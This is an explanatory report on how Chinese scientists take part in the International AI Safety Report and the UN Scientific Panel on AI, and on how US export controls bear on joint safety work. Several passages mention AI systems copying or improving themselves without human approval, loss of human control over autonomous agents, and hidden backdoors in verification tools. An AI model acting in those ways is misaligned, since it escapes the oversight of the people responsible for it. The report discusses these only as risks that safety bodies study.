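# China's part in the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

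## The two bodies and the ways a country's scientists enter them

Two international bodies review the scientific evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems, meaning those that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and how to manage the risks. The UK commissioned the Report after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

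Scientists from China work in both bodies. The case for such reviews is that they let governments with different interests at least start from the same facts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued from the experience of climate change that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. For AI, a picture trusted by only one of the two leading countries, the United States and China, would be of limited use. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the United States' share of computing power among the top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, and found that companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

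How far a Chinese scientist can affect either text depends on the role he or she holds. There are five.

| Role | Who chooses the person | Part in the text | Formal tie to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel | The person's own government | Comments on scope and drafts; can put a dissent on record | Holds that government's seat |
| Senior adviser to the Report | The Chair | Comments on a full draft | None |
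| Writer of the Report | The Chair | Drafts the text and shares control of it | None |
| Outside reviewer of the Report | The secretariat organises the review | Comments on drafts | None |
| Member of the UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Writes the assessment with the other members | None; promises to take no instructions |

### The International AI Safety Report

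At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK asked Bengio to deliver it and placed a secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

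An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The Chair's office also issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, explaining in a press release that the field moves too quickly for a single annual report (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Scientific Panel (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

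The Report describes methods of managing risk at length, and a regulator could easily draw conclusions from them, but no edition recommends specific policies.

The rules of procedure date from February 2024. They appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which bears the title that the Report then had. Strictly, they cover only the interim and first full editions, and the UK planned to review them before any later one. The account of method in the 2026 edition is close to them, however, and the two together give the following order of work:

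1. Each participating government or organisation nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel.
2. The Chair decides the scope, with that panel's advice.
3. The Chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers. The secretariat advises him on the writers.
4. The writers draft, and outside specialists read the early drafts.
5. A consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to the senior advisers, and to representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
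6. The secretariat collates the panel's comments. The writers and the Chair adopt the feedback they consider appropriate.
7. Where panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat look for consensus, and if they find none the Chair decides. The panel sees a near-final version, and a member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The 2024 rules give the Chair alone the final say on content, including its wording. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the independent writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. A nominee decides nothing under either description, and the 2026 edition limits the Expert Advisory Panel to "technical feedback only".

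The UK government has gone further, claiming that there was no government influence over the content of the 2025 edition. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the fact that serving officials commented on drafts, but it is defensible if "influence" means control.

A Chinese nominee may read drafts before publication, attend the panel's meetings (at least two for each report), argue for changes and record a dissent. The nominee may not write the text, choose its writers or stop publication. Nominees had some say over these rules, which the Chair and the panel agreed together.

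Under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, last updated in July 2025, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The 2024 rules do not include this duty, and the notice sets no deadline, reporting requirement or penalty for it, so it seems best to treat it as an expectation. To find out whether a nominee has met it, one has to look at what that person has said and published at home.

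Each seat on the panel belongs to a government, not to the person who fills it. The July 2025 list had no one for Australia or the Philippines because the UK was still awaiting nominations, and the 2024 rules call for membership to be reviewed after each summit. Governments have also chosen different kinds of people. Canada sent its chief science adviser and the United States sent a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, while Brazil, India and China sent professors. China's nominee on that list was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A professor's comments on a draft presumably commit a ministry to less than an official's would, which limits what one can infer from China's presence on the panel.

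Chinese scientists can also take part without Beijing's nomination. The Chair appoints senior advisers as individuals, and they see the same consolidated draft as the nominees. Two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers in 2026. Members of the writing group have more control over the text than advisers or Beijing's nominee, and the nominee can only comment. The group has included a staff member of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. That person has no formal link to the Chinese state.

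### The UN Scientific Panel

The High-level Advisory Body, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023, proposed the UN Scientific Panel. The General Assembly established the panel by consensus in August 2025. In the Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They excluded military AI and allowed the panel to issue thematic briefs as well.

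The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of states that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue. In September it published another report, on AI agents and the loss of human control, according to the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

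The UN panel's members write its assessment themselves. In the three months after first meeting in March 2026, they held a three-day in-person plenary and more than 60 online meetings. United Nations University staff helped draft and edit the assessment, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. The members claim "broad consensus" for the result, but no member has to endorse every point. The UN has no right to review or approve the findings, according to its *FAQ* on the panel.

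All 40 serve in a personal capacity, representing no government or employer. This has some legal substance, since members have the status of UN "experts on mission" and have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Outsiders cannot easily check how well members keep this promise when their careers depend on a state institution or, as with four of them, their main posts are at large American technology firms. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the preliminary report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. Their criticism is not hostile to the panel, since Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

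The UN panel's members were selected through an open call in September and October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, likewise reported the open call and the members' independence of any government. People often call the two Chinese members "China's nominees", which is wrong, or at least unsupported. Loose wording in the coverage is partly responsible. *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, puts "two nominations" beside the names of Germany and the United States,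 as if those countries had made them.

Governments could still put names forward, because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and Beijing may have done so. Neither the resolution nor the UN's FAQ identifies which of the 40 members were nominated by governments, so it is safest to describe Haitao Song and Jian Wang as "the two Chinese members". No nationality may have more than two members.

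Governments have less control over both AI bodies than over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for scientific assessments of this kind. Governments in the IPCC help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, said that assessments take six to seven years as a result, and that approval has become harder as climate policy has become more contentious. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Neither AI body has an approval step, so publishing a finding does not commit Beijing to it, even if Chinese scientists helped to write it.

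A nominee who objects to a passage in the Report can have the objection printed. The UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, was criticised by Tucker and colleagues for publishing no method for settling disagreements and for presenting a consensus that smoothed over differences. Unless the Panel's members talk about it, outsiders cannot tell what Song or Wang argued for, or whether it changed the text.

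### What credibility in Beijing means

Credibility in Beijing includes acceptance by Chinese officials, use in Chinese policy documents, and use by Chinese experts. These should be judged separately because one can occur without the others. Oweke similarly distinguishes political legitimacy, which governments grant to bodies they see as responsive and representative, from scientific credibility, which depends on rigour and independence. A Chinese laboratory might rely on the Report's evidence while the foreign ministry ignored it, or a diplomat might praise the UN Scientific Panel because it belongs to the UN and have no opinion on its findings.

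The best evidence of acceptance by officials would be a ministry or a senior leader endorsing particular findings, or a government office publishing the text as its own reference. Australia's industry department, for example, carries the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) on its website and names the country's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel, and it did the same with the second Key Update. Nominating someone to that panel or joining the consensus on resolution 79/325 is weaker evidence, because each shows acceptance of a process but not of the content. Coverage in state media is weaker still. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reported the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report two days after its release and described it largely in the panel's own terms. That coverage makes the report known in China, but it is not an official position on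 it.

In policy documents, the clearest sign is a citation by name in a State Council plan, a regulation or a national technical standard. Uncited borrowing might count if a definition or threshold is distinctive enough to trace and the Chinese text is the later one. Resemblance alone should count for little, because both bodies synthesise existing research and Chinese drafters who read the same papers could produce the same list of risks without reading either report.

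Use by experts, which includes citations in research papers, teaching materials and think-tank analysis, is probably the easiest to find and the easiest to overrate. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a commentary on the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report five days after its release and drew attention to the two Chinese scientists among its authors. The commentary shows prompt interest, but use would mean building on the findings. A nominee who promotes the Report in China is doing what the UK's membership notice asks, so his talks and articles are good evidence that the findings circulated but poor evidence that anyone else accepted them. A citation from a researcher with no part in either body is stronger evidence of acceptance.

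Even strong evidence on all three counts would not settle whether Chinese participation made the difference. Chinese officials might have accepted the UN Scientific Panel even without Chinese members, since China had joined the consensus that created it. The most direct evidence would be a Chinese official or author citing the presence of Chinese scientists as a reason to take a finding seriously. Without such a statement, one can compare cases, for instance by checking whether Chinese use of the Report rose or fell as Chinese participation in it changed, but that test is weak because there are only a few editions to compare.

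## November 2023 to May 2024: the Chinese names on the interim report

China's part in the Report began with an invitation that divided the UK's governing Conservative Party. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed on 19 September 2023 that China could attend the Bletchley summit, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). News had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an allegation he denied. Cleverly argued, HuffPost UK reported, that the government could not keep the public safe from AI's risks if it left out one of the technology's leading nations.

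Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, pressed Rishi Sunak to cancel China's invitation. She argued that China would not abide by any agreement made at the summit and that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control (Forrest and Devlin 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engagement made Britain look weak. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a harder line on China, welcomed the invitation but conceded that Chinese officials might "see what everyone is up to" and then go their own way. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

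These objections are weaker against the Report than against a summit declaration. Truss doubted that China would keep its promises, but participants in the Report make none. Seely worried about what China might learn, but the Report summarises existing research, so a Chinese reader of the drafts would probably have learned little that was secret.

### What China agreed to at Bletchley

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, to the summit. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Wu used the opening session to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, his delegation wanted more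 say for developing countries and an international mechanism "with universal participation". The UN fits that description much better than an invitation-only summit does. It is also China's traditionally preferred venue, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025).

China and every other nation present nonetheless signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, a China Daily report (Gale and Xing, 2023). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the Report grew out of their commitment to study the risks together.

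Britain had reserved the second day for "like-minded" governments, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. His ministry announced a day later that he had attended the closed ministerial meeting. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) gave several possible reasons for the silence about his attendance, among them Wu's junior rank and a British wish to show a united front. A British spokesperson would not comment.

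Beijing seems to have accepted only one of the two statements issued that day. The UK government (2023) issued a statement on safety testing, under which governments would work together to evaluate frontier models and share the results where they could do so safely. China did not support it, and the Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which set up the Report, lists China among the countries that "have agreed to support" it. Beijing may have treated the two differently because joint testing might have placed demands on Chinese companies, while a review of existing research does not.

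The statement is fairly weak evidence that China backed the Report at this stage, because the UK wrote it as chair of the summit. Stronger evidence is that China filled its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members the UK announced on 1 February 2024. In the UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that all the countries behind the declaration would "have a hand in its writing", which overstated a nominee's role.

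### The participants

The UK government (2024) published the interim edition on 17 May 2024, before the next AI summit, in Seoul. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists 75 contributing experts. Four of them worked at institutions in mainland China: one nominee, two senior advisers and one writer. "Chinese" here refers to where people worked, because the list gives employers, not nationalities.

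**Yi Zeng** held China's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He also belongs to a national committee on AI governance that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, which sent Wu to Bletchley. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms, including one that AI should always remain under human control. At the time of the interim report he also sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body.

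Beijing knew Zeng's views on AI risk when it nominated him. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. In May of that year he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments did not have to explain their choices, so the nomination does not show that Beijing officially endorsed these views, but it does suggest that Beijing did not consider them disqualifying.

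**Andrew Yao** of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser. He is the only scientist in China with a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and his institute runs an undergraduate programme that supplies graduates to many of the country's leading AI start-ups and laboratories. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Singer and colleagues describe him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said there was "absolutely no question" that it would eliminate people if they did nothing.

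The interim report is much more guarded than that. It reports no consensus among experts on how likely a loss of control over AI is, or on when it might happen, and describes a wide range of futures as possible. Yao's listing as a senior adviser is therefore not evidence that the text expresses his opinion, or that he softened his opinion to fit it.

**Ya-Qin Zhang**, the other senior adviser from Tsinghua, was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He signed the same statement on extinction risk as Zeng.

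**Kwan Yee Ng** of Concordia AI was one of the 16 members of the writing group. Six of the others worked at American universities. Ng is less of a public figure than the three professors, and Concordia AI's work is probably the best guide to Ng's outlook. Concordia AI convened some of the early discussions of AI safety in China, according to Singer and colleagues, and attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

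The report lists two more contributors under the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Leila Khalatbari was in the writing group, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser until she took up a post at Meta. Counting them would raise the total from four to six and the number of writers from one to two. It seems better to keep them separate, because Hong Kong has its own university system and a post there is little evidence of a researcher's ties to Beijing.

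Zeng, Yao and Zhang were at one end of opinion on AI risk. All three had taken public positions on catastrophic risk by the time the interim report appeared or soon afterwards, and they were not typical of the officials the Report hoped to reach. Chinese regulators in 2023 were mainly concerned with politically sensitive content, as Singer and colleagues describe, and were putting more weight on innovation as a source of economic growth. If people like Zeng and Yao accepted the interim report, an outsider would learn little about whether the rest of the Chinese system would.

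### Ties to the Chair

Bengio had met his Tsinghua advisers, Yao and Zhang, in October 2023 at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao is a main convener of the series. At that first meeting, held near Oxford shortly before Bletchley, the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to stop uncontrolled frontier development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". A second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024 while work on the interim report was under way, produced a list of "red lines", such as AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval.

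Bengio and Yao also co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which the journal *Science* published three days after the interim report came out. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, was another co-author. The article warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It argues for a position, which the interim report was not supposed to do.

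The Chair appoints the senior advisers, so these contacts probably explain why Yao and Zhang were on the list, although this is an inference from the dates. The contacts are mixed evidence of Chinese support. Bengio could recruit eminent Chinese scientists within months, at a time when the British government would not publicly admit that a Chinese vice minister had been in the room. But Yao and Zhang shared many of his concerns before he became Chair, so their participation does not show that the Report persuaded anyone in China.

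Zeng differs somewhat because Beijing chose him. But he moved in the same circles, and the extinction statement he signed in 2023 is worded more strongly than anything in the interim report.

### The American nominee

The United States gave its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel to Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, which administers US export controls. The UK government lists him as senior adviser to the Secretary of Commerce for critical and emerging technologies.

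Before he joined the panel, Khan worked on chip controls as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he studied China's semiconductor industry and US trade policy. CSET's list of his papers includes one on using multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to protect international security and human rights. In remarks that CSET reproduces, he wanted policymakers to understand the technology well enough to target the rules and limit "collateral effects".

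He then went into government. His profile at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), where he was later a visiting professor, lists his time at the White House National Security Council and his experience in export controls. At the council he covered semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. He also advised the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

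Zeng therefore sat on the panel, with the same rights, alongside someone who had helped make the intellectual case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Khan's nomination may not have been meant as a signal to Beijing. He was also the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, and the department housed the new US AI Safety Institute, so he was an obvious person to send.

### Dissent and influence

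Both entries on the interim report's "Differing views" page come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. In the first, he objected that the report's tone was excessively negative and might lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on democracy, education and the information ecosystem, and to include human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

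Zeng, as a panel member, was the only Chinese participant who could record a dissent, and he did not. Little can be inferred from this, because 31 of the 32 panel members, including Khan, recorded no dissent, and they cannot all have agreed with every sentence. The contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Zeng may have been content with the draft, won changes before the near-final version, or decided that an objection in print was not worth the trouble.

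The influence of the four on the interim report cannot be traced. Bengio thanked the panel for shaping the scope at the start and commenting on the full draft, so Zeng had at least two opportunities to influence the text. But the credits list contributors by group and do not show which writer drafted which section or which adviser's comments led to changes. According to a disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. None of the four seems to have said publicly what he or she contributed.

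Bengio kept all private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Alibaba and Tencent, which had gone to Bletchley, therefore had no part in writing it, and neither did Google or OpenAI. The report still cited research by companies.

The interim report has a section on the "global AI divide", a subject Bengio wanted the next edition to cover at more length. The section may or may not reflect Chinese influence. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation had urged governments to close the gap between countries in AI and in the capacity to govern it, and Zeng could have made the same point on the panel. But so could the nominees of Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and several other countries, which had at least as much reason to raise it.

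## January 2025: the first full report and the reach of US export controls

The first full edition of the Report came out at the end of January 2025 and covered the gap between countries at greater length. It was also the first edition on which companies could comment, and one of those companies was Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, the AI behind chatbots. In the same month, the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. This overlap can be used to test the claim that US export controls constrained Chinese participation.

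### Chinese AI in the January 2025 edition

The number of contributors rose from 75 to 96, but the same four people from mainland China took part, in the same roles. Ng was one of 28 writers, up from 16. The UK government published the edition, in which the secretariat also thanked Concordia AI as an organisation for its support and comments.

The interim report had described general-purpose AI research as concentrated in "a few Western countries and China". The full International AI Safety Report described AI research as concentrated mainly in two countries, the United States and China. It renamed the issue the "AI R&D divide" and treated it as a problem for low- and middle-income countries. Researchers there often cannot afford to train large models, so they tend to rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They depend on North American and Chinese companies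 for those models and for computing power. This places China among the countries that others depend on, whereas the Chinese delegation at Bletchley had spoken up for developing countries, so the wording at least does not restate Beijing's position.

The International AI Safety Report put the United States well ahead of every other country. American developers produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023, and American companies were the main buyers of Nvidia's H100, one of the most powerful AI chips at the time. The report attributed the divide mainly to cost. A top-tier chip sold for $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, a leading model typically needs thousands or tens of thousands of them, and training one could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

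This section of the International AI Safety Report does not mention that US rules had in effect barred Chinese companies from buying the H100 at any price. The section's focus on poorer countries, for which money is the main obstacle, may explain the omission, but it still leaves out a legal barrier that faced one of the two leading countries in AI.

The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Bengio then added a Chair's note on later developments, mostly about o3, a model from the American company OpenAI. It had done far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning, partly because it used more computing power on each problem. This makes a model expensive to use, and Bengio cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were succeeding in lowering the cost. He did not mention that DeepSeek is Chinese or discuss what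 R1 might imply about the chip controls. The usual rounds of comment were presumably over by then, so the decision to include R1 was probably Bengio's and not a Chinese contributor's.

### Zhipu as reviewer and as listed company

The edition credits 14 companies as industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Zhipu is the only Chinese company among them. Like the others, it could comment on a full draft but had no decision-making role.

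The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced Zhipu's listing on 15 January 2025. The rule appeared the next day in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025), and took effect immediately. It added 11 Chinese companies to the list. One was listed for its work on lithography, a step in chipmaking, and the other ten were Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, which trades as Zhipu AI, and nine related firms. BIS said in a single sentence that these ten "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research, and it named no project, customer or contract. The legal standard for listing an organisation is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests,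 or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Outsiders cannot judge from the rule how strong the facts were in this case.

Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it already had the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. Zhipu had a reason to reassure its customers, so its statement is weak evidence about the listing's effects.

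The listing cannot have affected Zhipu's comments on the January 2025 edition or the text itself, because writing had ended six weeks earlier. The UK government still printed Zhipu's name when it published the edition about two weeks after the listing. The chip controls, which dated from October 2022, had not kept Zhipu out either. No Chinese companies reviewed the 2026 edition, which fits the claim better but could have several causes.

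Nothing public connects Zhipu's listing with its work as a reviewer. Saif Khan, the US nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, worked for the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List. However, Commerce makes listing decisions by majority vote with the State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, and BIS mentioned the Report in neither the rule nor its press release.

### What the controls restrict

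US export controls are licensing rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter applying them to China works through roughly four steps:

1. Check whether the EAR cover the thing at all. They cover physical goods, software, and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. They apply to items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that depend on American technology.
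2. Check whether the item needs a licence for its destination. Advanced AI chips need one for China, and so does much of the technology for designing and making them.
3. Check who will receive it. If the recipient is on the Entity List, the exporter may need a licence even for items that other Chinese buyers can get freely. For Zhipu, the requirement extends to "all items subject to the EAR", which would include ordinary American software.
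4. Check how BIS will treat the application. For Zhipu there is a presumption of denial, so BIS will normally refuse. For some other cases it weighs each application on its merits.

The rules also cover re-exports from third countries and transfers within China. A British company that wanted to pass an American chip to Zhipu would need an American licence.

BIS notes in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that the list can include research institutions and individuals as well as businesses, so a university or a scientist could end up in Zhipu's position. But the list only restricts what people may send to an organisation, and they can still talk to it, buy from it or read its work. Zhipu sent its comments on the draft from Beijing to London, and the secretariat would not have needed an American licence to receive them even if they had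 come a month after the listing.

### The exclusion for published research

The secretariat did have to send Zhipu a draft, so an exclusion in the EAR matters. The regulations do not cover "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Zhipu's licence requirement applies only to items subject to the EAR, so anyone may send Zhipu a journal article, a public dataset or a link to the Report itself.

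The exclusion also covers manuscripts that authors send to co-authors, editors or reviewers and intend to publish. A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.

The Report fits these exclusions well, though not perfectly. It summarises existing research, most of it public, and the UK government publishes it for anyone to download. The provision on manuscripts refers to journals and similar publications, and a lawyer could dispute whether a government report counts as one. This probably matters little, because a description of known risks seldom contains the information a reader would need to develop or produce a controlled item.

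The exclusion covers only information that is public or about to become public. If an American company had supported a comment on the draft by sending all the reviewers, including Zhipu, confidential details of how it trained a model, it would probably have needed a licence after 16 January 2025. The Report's procedure did not require such an exchange.

### Where joint work would meet the rules

The controls can restrict joint safety research much more than a literature review, starting with the model being tested. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. The US government first controlled the export of weights in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

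In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Researchers in allied countries also lost access, which suggests that the obstacle to joint testing is no longer specific to China.

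In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with those of leading closed American models. They ran the American models with safeguards disabled to measure their full ability. A Chinese institute that joined such a test on equal terms would also need access to those models without safeguards, and the US government seems very unlikely to license that.

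A public benchmark can be shared without a licence, but an unpublished technique for eliciting dangerous abilities from a model might count as controlled technology, depending on its subject. Sharing any unpublished technology subject to the EAR with a partner on the US Entity List, such as Zhipu, would require a licence.

Lending computing power can also require a licence, but only on a large scale. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 sets the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips in one data centre or a linked group. A modest shared experiment would stay well below that.

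Even with the licences in hand, governments may not want such work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question. It first considers why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies before. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The paper then examines four areas of safety research for four risks: that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

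| Area | Examples | Main risks the authors saw | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a backdoor in the tool | Easier |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, incident reporting, reviews of research | States steer the process to suit their own interests | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power, software for running tests | Partners use it to build more capable systems, or tamper with it | Harder |
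| Evaluations | Measuring what systems can do | Techniques that bring out a system's full ability help the rival; joint tests expose models | Harder |

These judgements are the 22 authors' own, made without surveying officials or scoring the risks. The paper leaves the benefits of each area for later work and does not conclude that governments should avoid the harder areas. None of the authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so the paper is better evidence of what Western specialists would tolerate than of what Beijing would.

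Bucknall and colleagues listed the Report under protocols, as an example of a review that states with very different interests had produced together. Their reasoning resembles that behind the EAR exclusion. Work on protocols collects knowledge that all the parties already have, so nobody needs to reveal anything sensitive. Bucknall's co-authors included Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead, so their good opinion of the Report is not independent. They did warn that political pressure could distort such reviews, with governments using them to advance national interests.

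### Changes up to December 2026

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip rules since the first full edition. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight models, notes that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stronger enforcement of the controls on computing power. In January 2026 BIS relaxed one of those controls. It stopped presuming it would deny applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing each one. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers.

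Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. In November it stopped shipping them without explanation. Beijing was also restricting H200 imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

BIS then moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Its rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in other restricted countries, remote access above the threshold of about 750 chips. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access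 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

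The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said it had never enforced. This seems to remove the general control on model weights that the Diffusion Rule introduced. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic suggests that the US government can still restrict particular models.

The Entity List changed less. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on a listed organisation to any company at least half owned by that organisation. This could affect a company like Zhipu, whose unlisted subsidiaries might otherwise receive items that Zhipu cannot. BIS suspended the rule that November during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

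Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that existing listings stay in force in the meantime. Removing Zhipu from the list would require all the agencies on the listing committee to agree, whereas adding it required only a majority.

None of these measures targeted published research. In December 2026, a Chinese scientist could still read, review and help write a survey of public literature with little or no restriction from the rules.

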